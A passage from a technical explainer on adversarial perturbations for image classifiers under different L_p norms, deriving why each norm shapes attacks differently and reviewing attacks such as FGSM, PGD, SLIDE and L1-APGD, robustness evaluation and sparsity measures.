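# Adversarial perturbations under different L_p norms: the patterns they form and the features a robust model must learn

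## What a norm-bounded adversarial perturbation is

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. A faint, computed pattern added to a photograph can make a classifier give it a different label, often with high confidence, even though the photograph looks the same to a person.

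Researchers have to choose what counts as a small change, and they nearly always do so with a norm, a rule that reduces a list of changes to one number for their size. They then allow any change whose norm stays under a fixed limit. The common norms rank changes differently. A faint haze over every pixel is small by one norm and large by another, and the reverse is roughly true of a dozen pixels switched from black to white. So a model can withstand every change that is small by one norm and still fail badly on changes that are small by another.

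### The attacker's problem

Much of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour pictures in ten classes. Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so it can be written as a vector $x$ of $d = 3{,}072$ numbers between 0 and 1. A classifier takes $x$, returns one score, or logit, per class, and predicts the class with the highest score. The scores also depend on the model's weights $\theta$, the numbers that training adjusts.

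Training uses a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, which measures how wrong the scores are when the correct label is $y$. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which converts the scores into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. It is near zero when the model gives the correct class a probability near one, and it grows without limit as that probability falls toward zero.

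Ordinary training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and moves the weights a little downhill. An attacker can run the same machinery on the image instead. The weights stay fixed, and the gradient $\nabla_x L$ has one entry for each of the 3,072 input values; an entry of 2 means that raising that value by a tiny amount $t$ raises the loss by about $2t$. The attacker wants to go uphill:

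$$\max_{\delta} \; L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon, \;\; x+\delta \in [0,1]^d.$$

Here $\delta$ is the perturbation and $\epsilon$ is the budget, the largest norm it may have. The last condition requires the result to be a valid image. The set of perturbations the attacker may use is called the threat model. When a norm and a budget define this set, it is called a ball, whatever its shape. The attacker maximises the loss because the predicted label changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient. This assumes a white-box attacker, who knows the model's weights, whereas a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs.

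### The norms, on a vector of four numbers

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give the general formula:

$$\|v\|_p = \left(\sum_{i} |v_i|^p\right)^{1/p}.$$

Take an image with only four values and the perturbation $v = (0.3,\, 0,\, -0.4,\, 0)$. L1 adds the absolute values and gives 0.7. L2 is ordinary Euclidean length, $\sqrt{0.09 + 0.16} = 0.5$. L-infinity is the largest absolute value, 0.4. L0 counts the entries that changed, here 2. (L0 is not strictly a norm, since doubling every change leaves the count as it was, but the literature treats it as one.)

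The perturbation $u = (0.2,\, -0.2,\, 0.2,\, 0.2)$ has an L0 of 4, an L1 of 0.8, an L2 of 0.4 and an L-infinity of 0.2. It is larger than $v$ by L0 and L1 but smaller by L2 and L-infinity.

### What the usual budgets allow

On CIFAR-10, the common budgets are 8/255 for L-infinity, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1, and *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) uses these values. The L-infinity budget is eight brightness steps on the usual 256-level scale, or about 0.031. The L1 budget is a much larger number because L1 adds up the changes to all 3,072 values in an image. Spread evenly, a budget of 12 allows a change of about 0.004 to each value.

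None of these balls contains another. If every value moves by 8/255, the L1 norm is $3{,}072 \times 8/255 \approx 96.4$, eight times the L1 budget, and the L2 norm is $\sqrt{3{,}072} \times 8/255 \approx 1.74$, more than three times the L2 budget. The same arithmetic works in the other directions:

| Perturbation | L-infinity (budget 0.031) | L2 (budget 0.5) | L1 (budget 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 values move by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96.4 |
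| One value moves by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All 3,072 values move by 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.5 | 27.7 |
| 24 values move by 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.45 | 12 |

All of these perturbations are possible on any image, because a value between 0 and 1 can always move by 0.5 in at least one direction. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models* (Croce and Hein, 2022) states that, in general, neither the L1 ball nor the L-infinity ball contains the other as long as the L1 budget is between $\epsilon_\infty$ and $d\,\epsilon_\infty$, which are 0.031 and 96.38 here.

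The pixel range matters more for L1 than for the other norms. The L1 ball allows a single value to change by 12, which is impossible in an image whose values run from 0 to 1. Earlier L1 attacks projected the perturbation onto the L1 ball and then clipped the image to the pixel range, which left part of the budget unused. *Mind the Box* shows that this made models look more robust under L1 than they were.

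### History, 2013 to 2017

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, first described adversarial examples for deep networks. They chose a wrong label and searched for the smallest L2 change to an image that made the network predict it. They found a barely visible change for every image and every network they studied. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left accuracy at 51% even though it made the digits hardly readable. A fair share of the perturbations also fooled other networks, including some trained on different data.

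Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that tiny input changes can have a large effect even on a linear model. Suppose a score is $w^\top x$ and an attacker may change each of $n$ inputs by at most $\epsilon$. Adding $\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ raises the score the most, by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. This increase grows with $n$, while the L-infinity norm of the perturbation stays at $\epsilon$. With 3,072 inputs, $m = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 8/255$, the score rises by about 9.6.

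Replacing $w$ with the loss gradient gives their fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack: $\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$. They preferred L-infinity because an 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255, so a classifier should not react when every value changes by less than that. When they trained an MNIST network partly on examples from this attack, regenerated as the weights changed, its error on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

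By 2016, defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, had apparently cut attackers' success rate from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner showed that the earlier attacks had been too weak by building stronger ones for L0, L2 and L-infinity, which succeeded on every image they tried.

The formulation that stuck came from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Their attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts at a random point inside the ball, takes a small step that raises the loss, projects the result back onto the allowed set (that is, moves it to the nearest allowed point), and repeats. For L-infinity one step is

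$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and the projection $\Pi$ only has to clip each value to within $\epsilon$ of the original and to the range from 0 to 1. Other norms call for a different step, and this is where the different shapes of perturbation come from.

The same paper writes the defence as a min-max problem:

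$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem from above. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that the model trains on the attacked images. This procedure, called adversarial training, takes a batch of images, runs PGD on them against the current weights, updates the weights to lower the loss on the results, and moves on to the next batch. The perturbations have to be recomputed as the weights change because one that fooled an earlier version of the model may not fool the current one. With ten PGD steps per batch, each update takes roughly eleven times as much compute as in ordinary training.

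PGD is not guaranteed to find the true inner maximum, because a neural network's loss surface can have many separate peaks. The evidence that it does well enough is experimental. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Their CIFAR-10 model kept 46% accuracy under their strongest attack.

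### Measuring robustness

Ideally, robust accuracy would be the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Computing this exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020, *RobustBench*), so researchers report the share that the model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack they tried. That figure is an upper bound, because a better attack can only lower it. Certified methods prove a lower bound, which is usually much lower than the reported figure.

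A robust accuracy also can't be interpreted without its threat model. In Croce and Hein's 2022 paper, a mid-sized network adversarially trained under L-infinity has a robust accuracy of 48.1% at an L-infinity budget of 8/255, but only 7.7% at an L1 budget of 12.

Gradient masking is the main reason measured robust accuracy comes out too high. A model masks its gradients when they give an attack no useful direction, so gradient-based attacks fail even though adversarial perturbations exist. The scale of the logits alone can cause this. Multiplying all of a model's logits by a large constant leaves every decision unchanged, but the probability of the predicted class rounds to 1 and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes a published CIFAR-10 model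 with this problem. Almost all the gradient values PGD got from it were zero, and dividing the logits by a constant gave a much more accurate measurement.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list signs of gradient masking: a one-step attack beats an iterative one, a black-box attack beats a white-box one, or random guessing inside the ball finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss. Another sign is an attack that sometimes fails with an unlimited budget, since the attacker could then replace the whole image. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) still ranks masking among the most common reasons why a defence looks effective and later breaks. Masking particularly complicates comparisons between norms, since Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness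 for Multiple Perturbations*, found that MNIST models trained against L-infinity attacks mask their gradients for attacks in other norms.

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in the 2020 paper, is the usual precaution. It runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that survived the ones before:

- PGD with an automatic step size on the cross-entropy loss
- the same on a loss built from a ratio of differences between logits, so that rescaling the logits cancels out
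- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label
- Square Attack, a black-box method that uses no gradients and so does not depend on their being informative

AutoAttack needs no tuning, which removes a common source of weak evaluations. On more than 50 published models, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. It is meant only as a minimum test. *Mind the Box* later added a version for L1. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports 73.71% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

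### Why use norms at all

A norm is a stand-in for whether a person would notice the perturbation, or at least whether they would still give the same label. Nobody can compute either of those, but $\|\delta\|_p$ is easy to compute and different laboratories will get the same answer. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) credits these checkable rules with much of the field's growth, but objects that hardly anyone has described a real security problem in which the attacker must stay inside a norm ball. This seems right, and it limits what robust accuracy can show. A model that fails inside a sensibly chosen ball has a real defect, but passing is only one narrow test of robustness.

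The norm also fails as a stand-in for human perception, in both directions. People hardly notice a slight rotation of a picture, yet the norm of the change is large, as in an example from *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022). A change within the budget can also alter what the picture shows. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reports such changes for classifiers trained to be robust within the same ball. The correct label had changed, but the classifier kept the old one. Training a model to give the same answer across the whole ball makes sense only if the correct answer is constant there, so the size of the budget has to be chosen carefully.

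*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) tested whether any $p$ matches human perception by asking people to judge when an altered image became just noticeably different. No pixel norm matched their judgements. The closest was $p = 3$, which hardly anyone uses, and even under that norm the judgements varied a lot.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) calls the standard L-infinity budget of 8/255 unrealistically strong, because simple detectors spot AutoAttack's perturbations at that size almost perfectly. The study that reported the 73.71% result found that people, too, misclassified many of the attacked images its best model got wrong, so some of the remaining gap to 100% is not a failure of the model.

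One alternative is a learned distance. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) bounds the attacker with LPIPS, which compares two images by their internal activations in a neural network, weighted to fit human judgements of similarity. LPIPS tracks perception better than pixel norms do, but it relies on a neural network, and *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) reports that imperceptible perturbations can often reverse the similarity rankings that such metrics produce. A sum of squares does not have that weakness, which is probably part of why norms remain the default.

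## Why each norm gives the perturbation a different shape

An attacker can change thousands of input values, but the norm of the perturbation must stay under a fixed limit. Some values affect the loss much more than others, and the choice of norm determines how much each change adds to the total. The L-infinity norm is the size of the largest change, so once one value has moved by 0.03, moving every other value by 0.03 does not increase it. The L1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes, so the attacker does best to put the entire perturbation into the value that raises the loss fastest. The L2 norm depends on the sum of the squared changes, so a small change to an untouched value adds little, while each further change to the same value adds more than the last.

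If the loss were linear in the input, its gradient and the norm would determine the best perturbation exactly. A neural network's loss isn't linear, but over a small ball a linear approximation is often good enough to predict the perturbation's shape, and PGD relies on this approximation at every step.

### The best perturbation for a linear loss

Write $g = \nabla_x L$ for the gradient at the original image. For a small perturbation,

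$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i.$$

The attacker maximizes the sum, called the gain here, while keeping $\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$. Each $\delta_i$ should have the same sign as $g_i$, since otherwise its term lowers the loss. The attacker then only has to choose the size of each $\delta_i$.

Suppose $p$ is finite and greater than 1. The constraint limits $\sum_i |\delta_i|^p$. Increasing $|\delta_i|$ slightly uses up this allowance at the rate $p|\delta_i|^{p-1}$ and adds to the gain at the rate $|g_i|$. If one value offered more gain per unit of allowance than another, the attacker could shift some of the budget to it and do better. So at the optimum the ratio $|g_i| / |\delta_i|^{p-1}$ is the same for every value, which means

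$$|\delta_i| \propto |g_i|^{1/(p-1)}.$$

The exponent is the norm's whole contribution to the shape. Everything else comes from the gradient.

| $p$ | Exponent $1/(p-1)$ | If one gradient entry is twice another, its change is |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 100 | about $10^{30}$ times as large |
| 1.5 | 2 | 4 times as large |
| 2 | 1 | twice as large |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.41 times as large |
| infinity | 0 | the same size |

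The full formula needs the dual norm of L_p, which is the L_q norm with $1/p + 1/q = 1$. L1 and L-infinity are each other's duals, and L2 is its own. The exponent $1/(p-1)$ equals $q-1$, and scaling the changes to use up the budget gives

$$\delta_i = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(g_i)\, \frac{|g_i|^{q-1}}{\|g\|_q^{q-1}}.$$

Summing the products $g_i\delta_i$ gives a gain of $\epsilon \|g\|_q$. By Hölder's inequality, $\sum_i g_i\delta_i$ never exceeds $\|g\|_q \|\delta\|_p$, so no perturbation within the budget gives a larger gain. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) derived the worst-case perturbation in this general form and substituted it into the training objective, which turned protection against small perturbations into a penalty on the gradient.

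For L-infinity, $q = 1$ and the exponent is zero, so every value moves by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of its gradient's sign. This is the fast gradient sign method. For L2, the perturbation is $\epsilon g / \|g\|_2$, a scaled copy of the gradient. As $p$ falls toward 1, the exponent grows without limit, and at $p = 1$ the whole budget goes to the entry with the largest $|g_i|$. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) points out that if several entries tie for largest, any division of the budget among them is equally good. An L1 perturbation can therefore be spread over many entries if they all tie, although exact ties are unlikely in a real network.

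### A gradient of four numbers

For $g = (4, 2, -2, 1)$, the L1 norm is 9, the L2 norm is 5 and the L-infinity norm is 4. To gain 0.9, the attacker needs a budget of at least 0.9 divided by the dual norm of $g$, which is $0.9/9 = 0.1$ for L-infinity, $0.9/5 = 0.18$ for L2 and $0.9/4 = 0.225$ for L1. The table adds $p = 1.5$ for comparison.

| Norm the attacker minimises | Perturbation | Its L1 | Its L2 | Its L-infinity |
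|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | (0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| L2 | (0.144, 0.072, −0.072, 0.036) | 0.324 | 0.18 | 0.144 |
| L1.5 | (0.178, 0.044, −0.044, 0.011) | 0.278 | 0.189 | 0.178 |
| L1 | (0.225, 0, 0, 0) | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.225 |

All four perturbations raise the linear loss by 0.9, and in each of the last three columns, the perturbation built for that norm has the smallest number. The first value contributes 44% of the increase in loss under L-infinity, 64% under L2, 79% under L1.5 and all of it under L1.

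How far apart the shapes are also depends on the gradient. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, give the angle between the L2 and L-infinity perturbations:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_2 \sqrt{d}}.$$

In the example, this cosine is $9/(5 \times 2) = 0.9$, which gives an angle of about 26 degrees. If all entries of $g$ had the same absolute value, the angle would be zero and the two attacks would produce the same perturbation. The angle is larger when a few entries dominate. Mehouachi and Jabari use the square of $\|g\|_1/\|g\|_2$ as a rough count of how many entries the gradient is spread over, here 3.24 out of 4. An L2 perturbation is exactly as concentrated as the gradient it copies, so it has no fixed degree of sparsity.

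The L1 and L-infinity perturbations can't align in this way. The L1 perturbation changes a single value and the L-infinity perturbation changes all $d$ values by the same amount, so the cosine of the angle between them is $1/\sqrt{d}$ for any gradient with no zeros and no ties. The angle is 60 degrees with four values and 89 degrees with the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image.

### Corners of the balls

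The same result can be seen geometrically with two input values, where the L1 ball is a diamond with its corners on the axes, the L-infinity ball is a square with its corners on the diagonals, and the L2 ball is a disc. A linear loss is constant along any line perpendicular to $g$. As such a line moves outwards in the direction of $g$, the last point of the ball it touches is the best perturbation. On the diamond and the square, this point is a corner, unless the line is parallel to a side. On the disc, it is the point in the direction of $g$.

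In 3,072 dimensions, the L1 ball has 6,144 corners, and each is a perturbation that changes a single value. The L-infinity ball has $2^{3072}$ corners, and each changes every value by exactly $\epsilon$.

Corners also make the perturbation insensitive to most changes in the gradient and very sensitive to a few. If the last entry of $g$ shrinks from 1 to 0.001, the L-infinity perturbation still changes that value by 0.1, even though this change now contributes almost nothing. If the entry then falls to −0.001, the change flips to −0.1, while the L2 perturbation barely changes. Mehouachi and Jabari show that the one-step perturbation varies continuously with the gradient for any finite $p \geq 2$, even as gradient entries approach zero, but not for L-infinity. Much of an L-infinity perturbation can therefore fall on values that hardly affect the model, with signs that a slightly different gradient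 would have reversed.

### Pixel limits

The perturbations described so far could push image values outside the valid range of 0 to 1. Within that range, no value can change by more than 1, so an attacker who uses a full L1 budget of 12 must change at least 12 values. The attacker changes exactly 12 only if each of them starts at one end of the range and the gradient points toward the other end.

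A pixel value $x_i$ can move only so far in the direction of its gradient $g_i$ before it leaves the range [0, 1]. That distance is $1 - x_i$ if $g_i$ is positive and $x_i$ if it is negative. Croce and Hein derive the best L1 step under this limit. They move the values in decreasing order of $|g_i|$, each as far as it can go, until the budget runs out, and the last value gets whatever remains. For an image of uniformly random values and a budget of 12, they prove that this step changes at least 18.5 values on average. The exact average, computed numerically, is above 24, which makes sense because a value can move half the pixel range on average. Photographs aren't uniform noise, so the number of values changed depends on the image as well as the gradient.

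Suppose the image in the earlier example is $x = (0.9, 0.5, 0.3, 0.5)$, with the same gradient and budgets. The first value can now increase by only 0.1 before it reaches the maximum of 1.

- Under L1, computing the perturbation first and clipping it afterwards leaves (0.1, 0, 0, 0), a gain of 0.4. The best valid perturbation spends the other 0.125 on the second value, for a gain of 0.65.
- Under L2, clipping gives a gain of 0.72. Rescaling the other three values to use the freed budget gives (0.1, 0.100, −0.100, 0.050), a gain of 0.85.
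- Under L-infinity nothing is lost. Each value has its own separate limit, so clipping is already optimal.

Ignoring the pixel range does the most harm when $p$ is near 1, because the budget is then riding on a few large changes. Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, solved the problem for every $p$ above 1:

$$\delta_i = \mathrm{sign}(g_i)\,\min\left\{\gamma_i,\; \left(\frac{|g_i|}{p\mu}\right)^{1/(p-1)}\right\},$$

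where $\gamma_i$ is the room. This is the exponent from the unconstrained problem with a cap on each value. The number $\mu > 0$ acts as a price on the budget: lowering it makes all the uncapped changes grow, and the solver picks the $\mu$ at which the perturbation's norm reaches $\epsilon$. (If every value hits its cap first, the limit on the norm has no effect.) Finding $\mu$ takes little more work than sorting the values.

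### Repairing the L1 attack: SLIDE and L1-APGD

PGD applies the linear solution repeatedly in small steps, each being the perturbation of norm $\alpha$ that most increases the linearized loss. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, call this projected steepest descent and note that a plain gradient step would be too short because gradients at clean images tend to be tiny.

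This works well for L-infinity and L2. For L1, the best linear step changes only one value, so ten iterations change at most ten. Adversarial training is usually limited to ten or twenty iterations, which would be too few to use the full perturbation budget on a typical image.

Tramèr and Boneh deal with this in an attack they call SLIDE, short for sparse L1 descent. It deliberately takes a step that is less sparse than the linear optimum. Starting from a zero perturbation, it repeats the following:

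1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current perturbed image.
2. Ignore entries whose value is already at 0 or 1 when the gradient points out of the range.
3. Find a chosen percentile of the absolute gradient entries. Replace the entries at or above it by their signs and set the rest to zero.
4. Divide by the number of entries kept, so that the step has an L1 norm of 1, and multiply by the step size.
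5. Add the step to the perturbation and project onto the L1 ball.

With the 99th percentile on CIFAR-10, each step moves about 31 values by equal amounts. The projection then restores some sparsity. To return to the L1 ball, it reduces the size of every change by the same amount and sets any change smaller than that amount to zero.

Croce and Hein found that the 99th percentile worked best on average for CIFAR-10, but that the best percentile differed between classifiers. Tramèr and Boneh found that a fixed percentile caused a worse problem in training, because the model overfit to it and did not become robust in general. They therefore drew the percentile at random between 80 and 99.5 for each attack, so a step on CIFAR-10 changes between about 15 and 614 values.

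L1-APGD, from Croce and Hein, uses the same form of step as SLIDE but automatically chooses how many values to change. It starts by changing a fifth of all values per step, which makes fast progress. Then, after every 4% of its iterations, it counts the values changed in the best perturbation found so far and sets the next steps to change two-thirds as many. The step size starts at the full budget. If the number of values per step has hardly fallen since the last check, the attack divides the step size by 1.5, down to a minimum of a tenth of the budget. Otherwise it resets the step size to the full budget and restarts from the best perturbation. Late in the run, each step changes on the order of $2\epsilon$ values, roughly the number predicted in theory for the best step, although the algorithm doesn't enforce it.

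The attack also improves when it projects directly onto the set of valid images inside the L1 ball, and when it starts in a larger ball. It spends the first 30% of its iterations in a ball of three times the budget, the next 30% in a ball of twice the budget, and the rest in a ball of the real budget. The strongest perturbations probably lie on thin edges of the allowed set, which are slow to reach from inside that set but are in the interior of a larger ball.

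With 100 iterations at a budget of 12, SLIDE reduced one L2-trained CIFAR-10 model to 32.3% accuracy and L1-APGD reduced it to 27.1%. Croce and Hein tested 12 models, and L1-APGD was the strongest attack on all but one, which was already known to mask its gradients. A good L1 attack also matters for training. They cite a model that Maini and colleagues trained with plain L1 PGD, which was less than 8% robust at the same budget. Croce and Hein suspect that plain L1 PGD keeps producing perturbations of about the same sparsity, so the model is never trained on the rest of the L1 ball.

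### Frank-Wolfe attacks and the norms in between

PGD needs a projection, and no efficient one is known for norms other than L1, L2 and L-infinity. Frank-Wolfe attacks avoid it. At each iteration the attack solves the linear problem over the whole ball, which gives a target perturbation $\bar\delta_k$, and then moves part of the way toward it:

$$\delta_{k+1} = (1-\gamma_k)\,\delta_k + \gamma_k\,\bar\delta_k.$$

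The ball is convex, so a weighted average of two points inside it is also inside, and the attack never leaves the allowed set. *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (Tsiligkaridis and Roberts, 2020) uses the dual-norm formula for the target at every $p$.

The main weakness of Frank-Wolfe attacks is the choice of step size $\gamma_k$. In Tramèr and Boneh's comparison, SLIDE raised the loss much further than an earlier Frank-Wolfe attack for L1. They suspected the cause was the earlier attack's step sizes, which shrink in proportion to $1/k$ and so give the first few steps a lot of influence. This works for convex problems, but it makes the attack more likely to get stuck at a poor local maximum of a network's loss. Boreiko and colleagues use larger late steps, of the form $M/(2+\sqrt{k})$, and adjust $M$ during the attack. They also include the pixel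 limits in each linear problem they solve.

The researchers built this attack to explain classifiers. They used a model adversarially trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and searched for the change that would make it most confident in some other class. Under L1 the changes were extremely sparse, and in a picture of a dung beetle single pixels took on extreme, unnatural colours. Under L2 the changes spread into the background. The researchers chose $p = 1.5$, where the changes stayed mostly on the object. This progression is expected from the exponents, but these are selected pictures, and measuring sparsity properly takes more care.

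In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary $\ell_p$ Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Eilers, Duhme and Jiang (2026) stopped at $p = 1.01$ because values closer to L1 were numerically unstable. The instability probably comes from raising gradient entries to the power of 100 or more.

### L0 attacks

An L0 budget limits how many values may change, but not how far each may move. For a linear loss, the attacker's best strategy is to multiply each $|g_i|$ by the distance that value can move before reaching its limit, then push the $k$ values with the largest products all the way to their limits. This can pick different values from an L1 attack. In the four-value image above, an L1 attacker changes the first value first because it has the steepest gradient, but that value can move only 0.1, for a gain of 0.4. Changing the second value can gain 1.0, so an L0 attacker with one value to change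 would choose that one.

The linear approximation is least reliable here, because the changes are as large as the pixel range allows. The count of changed values is also hard to optimise. It jumps by whole numbers, so it has no useful gradient, and its ball isn't convex, because the average of two perturbations that each change ten values may change twenty. Eilers and colleagues list attacks that work around this by altering a single pixel, by minimising the number of changed pixels while also limiting how much each one changes, or by using gradients on a relaxed version of the count.

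In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) classify L0 and L1 as sparse threat models and L2 and L-infinity as dense ones. They note that robustness to dense perturbations may not carry over to sparse ones, and that available benchmarks omit sparse perturbations.

### Where the linear account breaks

For a linear loss, dividing by a dual norm is enough to find the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Scionis and colleagues note that for a real network, this perturbation has no closed-form solution, so attacks have to search for it step by step. The gradient changes during the search, so using the formula at the original image can change the wrong values or move them in the wrong direction.

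Mehouachi and Jabari show for $p \ge 2$ that the true optimum $\delta^*$ still satisfies the dual-norm formula, provided that $g$ is the gradient at the perturbed image $x + \delta^*$ rather than at the original image $x$. An optimal L2 perturbation is therefore still a scaled copy of a gradient, but the attacker doesn't know that gradient in advance. Their argument assumes that the loss is convex over the ball, which puts the maximum on the boundary. The evidence for convexity comes from plots of the loss around CIFAR-10 training images, where it appeared within a few epochs (passes through the training data). If the loss peaks inside the ball instead, the gradient there is zero and the formula no longer applies.

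They also give a condition under which the attacker can find the L2 optimum by applying the formula, recomputing the gradient and applying it again. This converges if

$$K = \frac{2\epsilon\,\|\nabla_x^2 L\|}{\|\nabla_x L\|_2} < 1,$$

where $\nabla_x^2 L$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures curvature. Roughly, the gradient must not change much across the ball compared with its size at the start. A larger budget makes this harder to satisfy. L-infinity is at a disadvantage here, because the corners of its usual CIFAR-10 ball lie more than three times as far from the image, in L2 distance, as the edge of the usual L2 ball, and the linear approximation has to hold all the way out.

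Repeated stepping pulls an L-infinity perturbation away from its corner whenever the gradient's signs change along the way. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts make this precise for Frank-Wolfe attacks, where the final perturbation is a weighted average of all the targets. Each L-infinity target is a corner. If a value's gradient is positive at one step and negative at the next, the two changes partly cancel, and that value ends up somewhere between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. They measure the effect by the ratio $R$ of the perturbation's L2 norm to the largest it could be, which is the distance to a corner. Their result amounts to

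$$R^2 = 1 - 4\sum_{l<j} w_l\, w_j\, s_{lj},$$

where $w_l$ is the weight on step $l$, and $s_{lj}$ is the share of values whose gradient has opposite signs at steps $l$ and $j$. With two equally weighted steps whose signs disagree on a quarter of the values, the ratio is $\sqrt{0.75} \approx 0.87$. A ratio of 1 means that no sign ever changed, in which case the whole attack was equivalent to one fast-gradient-sign step.

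On CIFAR-10, with 20 steps and a budget of 8/255, this ratio was close to 1 for adversarially trained models in three architectures and clearly lower for standard models. So the linear account describes L-infinity attacks on robust models better than attacks on standard models. The test requires Frank-Wolfe because PGD with a large step size drives values to $\pm\epsilon$ through clipping alone, which makes a PGD perturbation at a corner weak evidence that the loss is linear.

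Training can also destroy the linearity that an attack depends on. If adversarial training uses only a single L-infinity step to save time, the model may still withstand that step while its accuracy against multi-step attacks collapses, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts trained such a model for 30 epochs. Its robustness peaked around epoch 15 and began to collapse around epoch 23, and the ratio above fell at the same time. The fall was visible even with a two-step attack, which fooled the model only 16% of the time. By then the loss curved so sharply that the corner chosen by one step was no longer close to the worst perturbation.

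Mehouachi and Jabari report that single-step training collapsed under L-infinity at 8/255 and stayed stable under L2 at 32/255. They attribute this to gradients concentrated in a few entries, which L-infinity steps treat the same as all the others. The comparison is uneven because the L2 budget is much smaller. It is about 0.125, a quarter of the usual one, and a corner of the L-infinity ball is about 14 times as far from the image as that budget allows. Croce and Hein also found catastrophic overfitting under L1 with multi-step PGD, so the problem isn't confined to L-infinity or to single steps.

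The linear account fails completely when the gradient carries no information. Tramèr and Boneh traced the gradient masking in an L-infinity-trained MNIST model to its first layer, whose learned filters output zero until a pixel exceeds 0.3 or 0.7. Most MNIST pixels are black background at 0, so an L-infinity attacker with a budget of 0.3 can't activate these filters. An L1 or L2 attacker can, by pushing a few background pixels well past the threshold. But the filters' output is flat around a pixel value of 0, so the gradient through them is zero and a linear approximation of the loss doesn't indicate which pixels to push. Under L1, the gradient-based attack SLIDE left the model with 66.9% accuracy, while an attack that uses no gradients cut it to 15.0%. Under L2, PGD left it with 78.1% and a gradient-free attack with 14.0%.

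## How sparse, smooth and spread out real perturbations are

The linear account predicts that perturbations become more concentrated as $p$ falls toward 1. Measurements of real attacks confirm that L2 perturbations are much more concentrated than L-infinity ones. Between $p = 1$ and $p = 2$ the results are less consistent, and the sparsest perturbations don't reliably come from $p = 1$.

### Measures of concentration

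The simplest measure is the share of pixels that the attack changes at all, which is the L0 count divided by the size of the image. It treats a change of 0.0001 the same as a change of 1. Eilers and colleagues argue that tiny changes are imperceptible, so they also use two measures that account for the size of each change.

One is the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income. Sort the absolute changes from smallest to largest, $c_1 \le \dots \le c_N$, and compute

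$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{c_k}{\|c\|_1}\cdot\frac{N-k+\tfrac12}{N}.$$

The index is 0 when all changes have the same size and $1 - 1/N$ when only one value changes. The other is the Hoyer measure, which uses the ratio of the L1 norm to the L2 norm:

$$H = \frac{\sqrt{N} - \|c\|_1/\|c\|_2}{\sqrt{N}-1}.$$

It runs from 0 for equal changes to exactly 1 for a single change.

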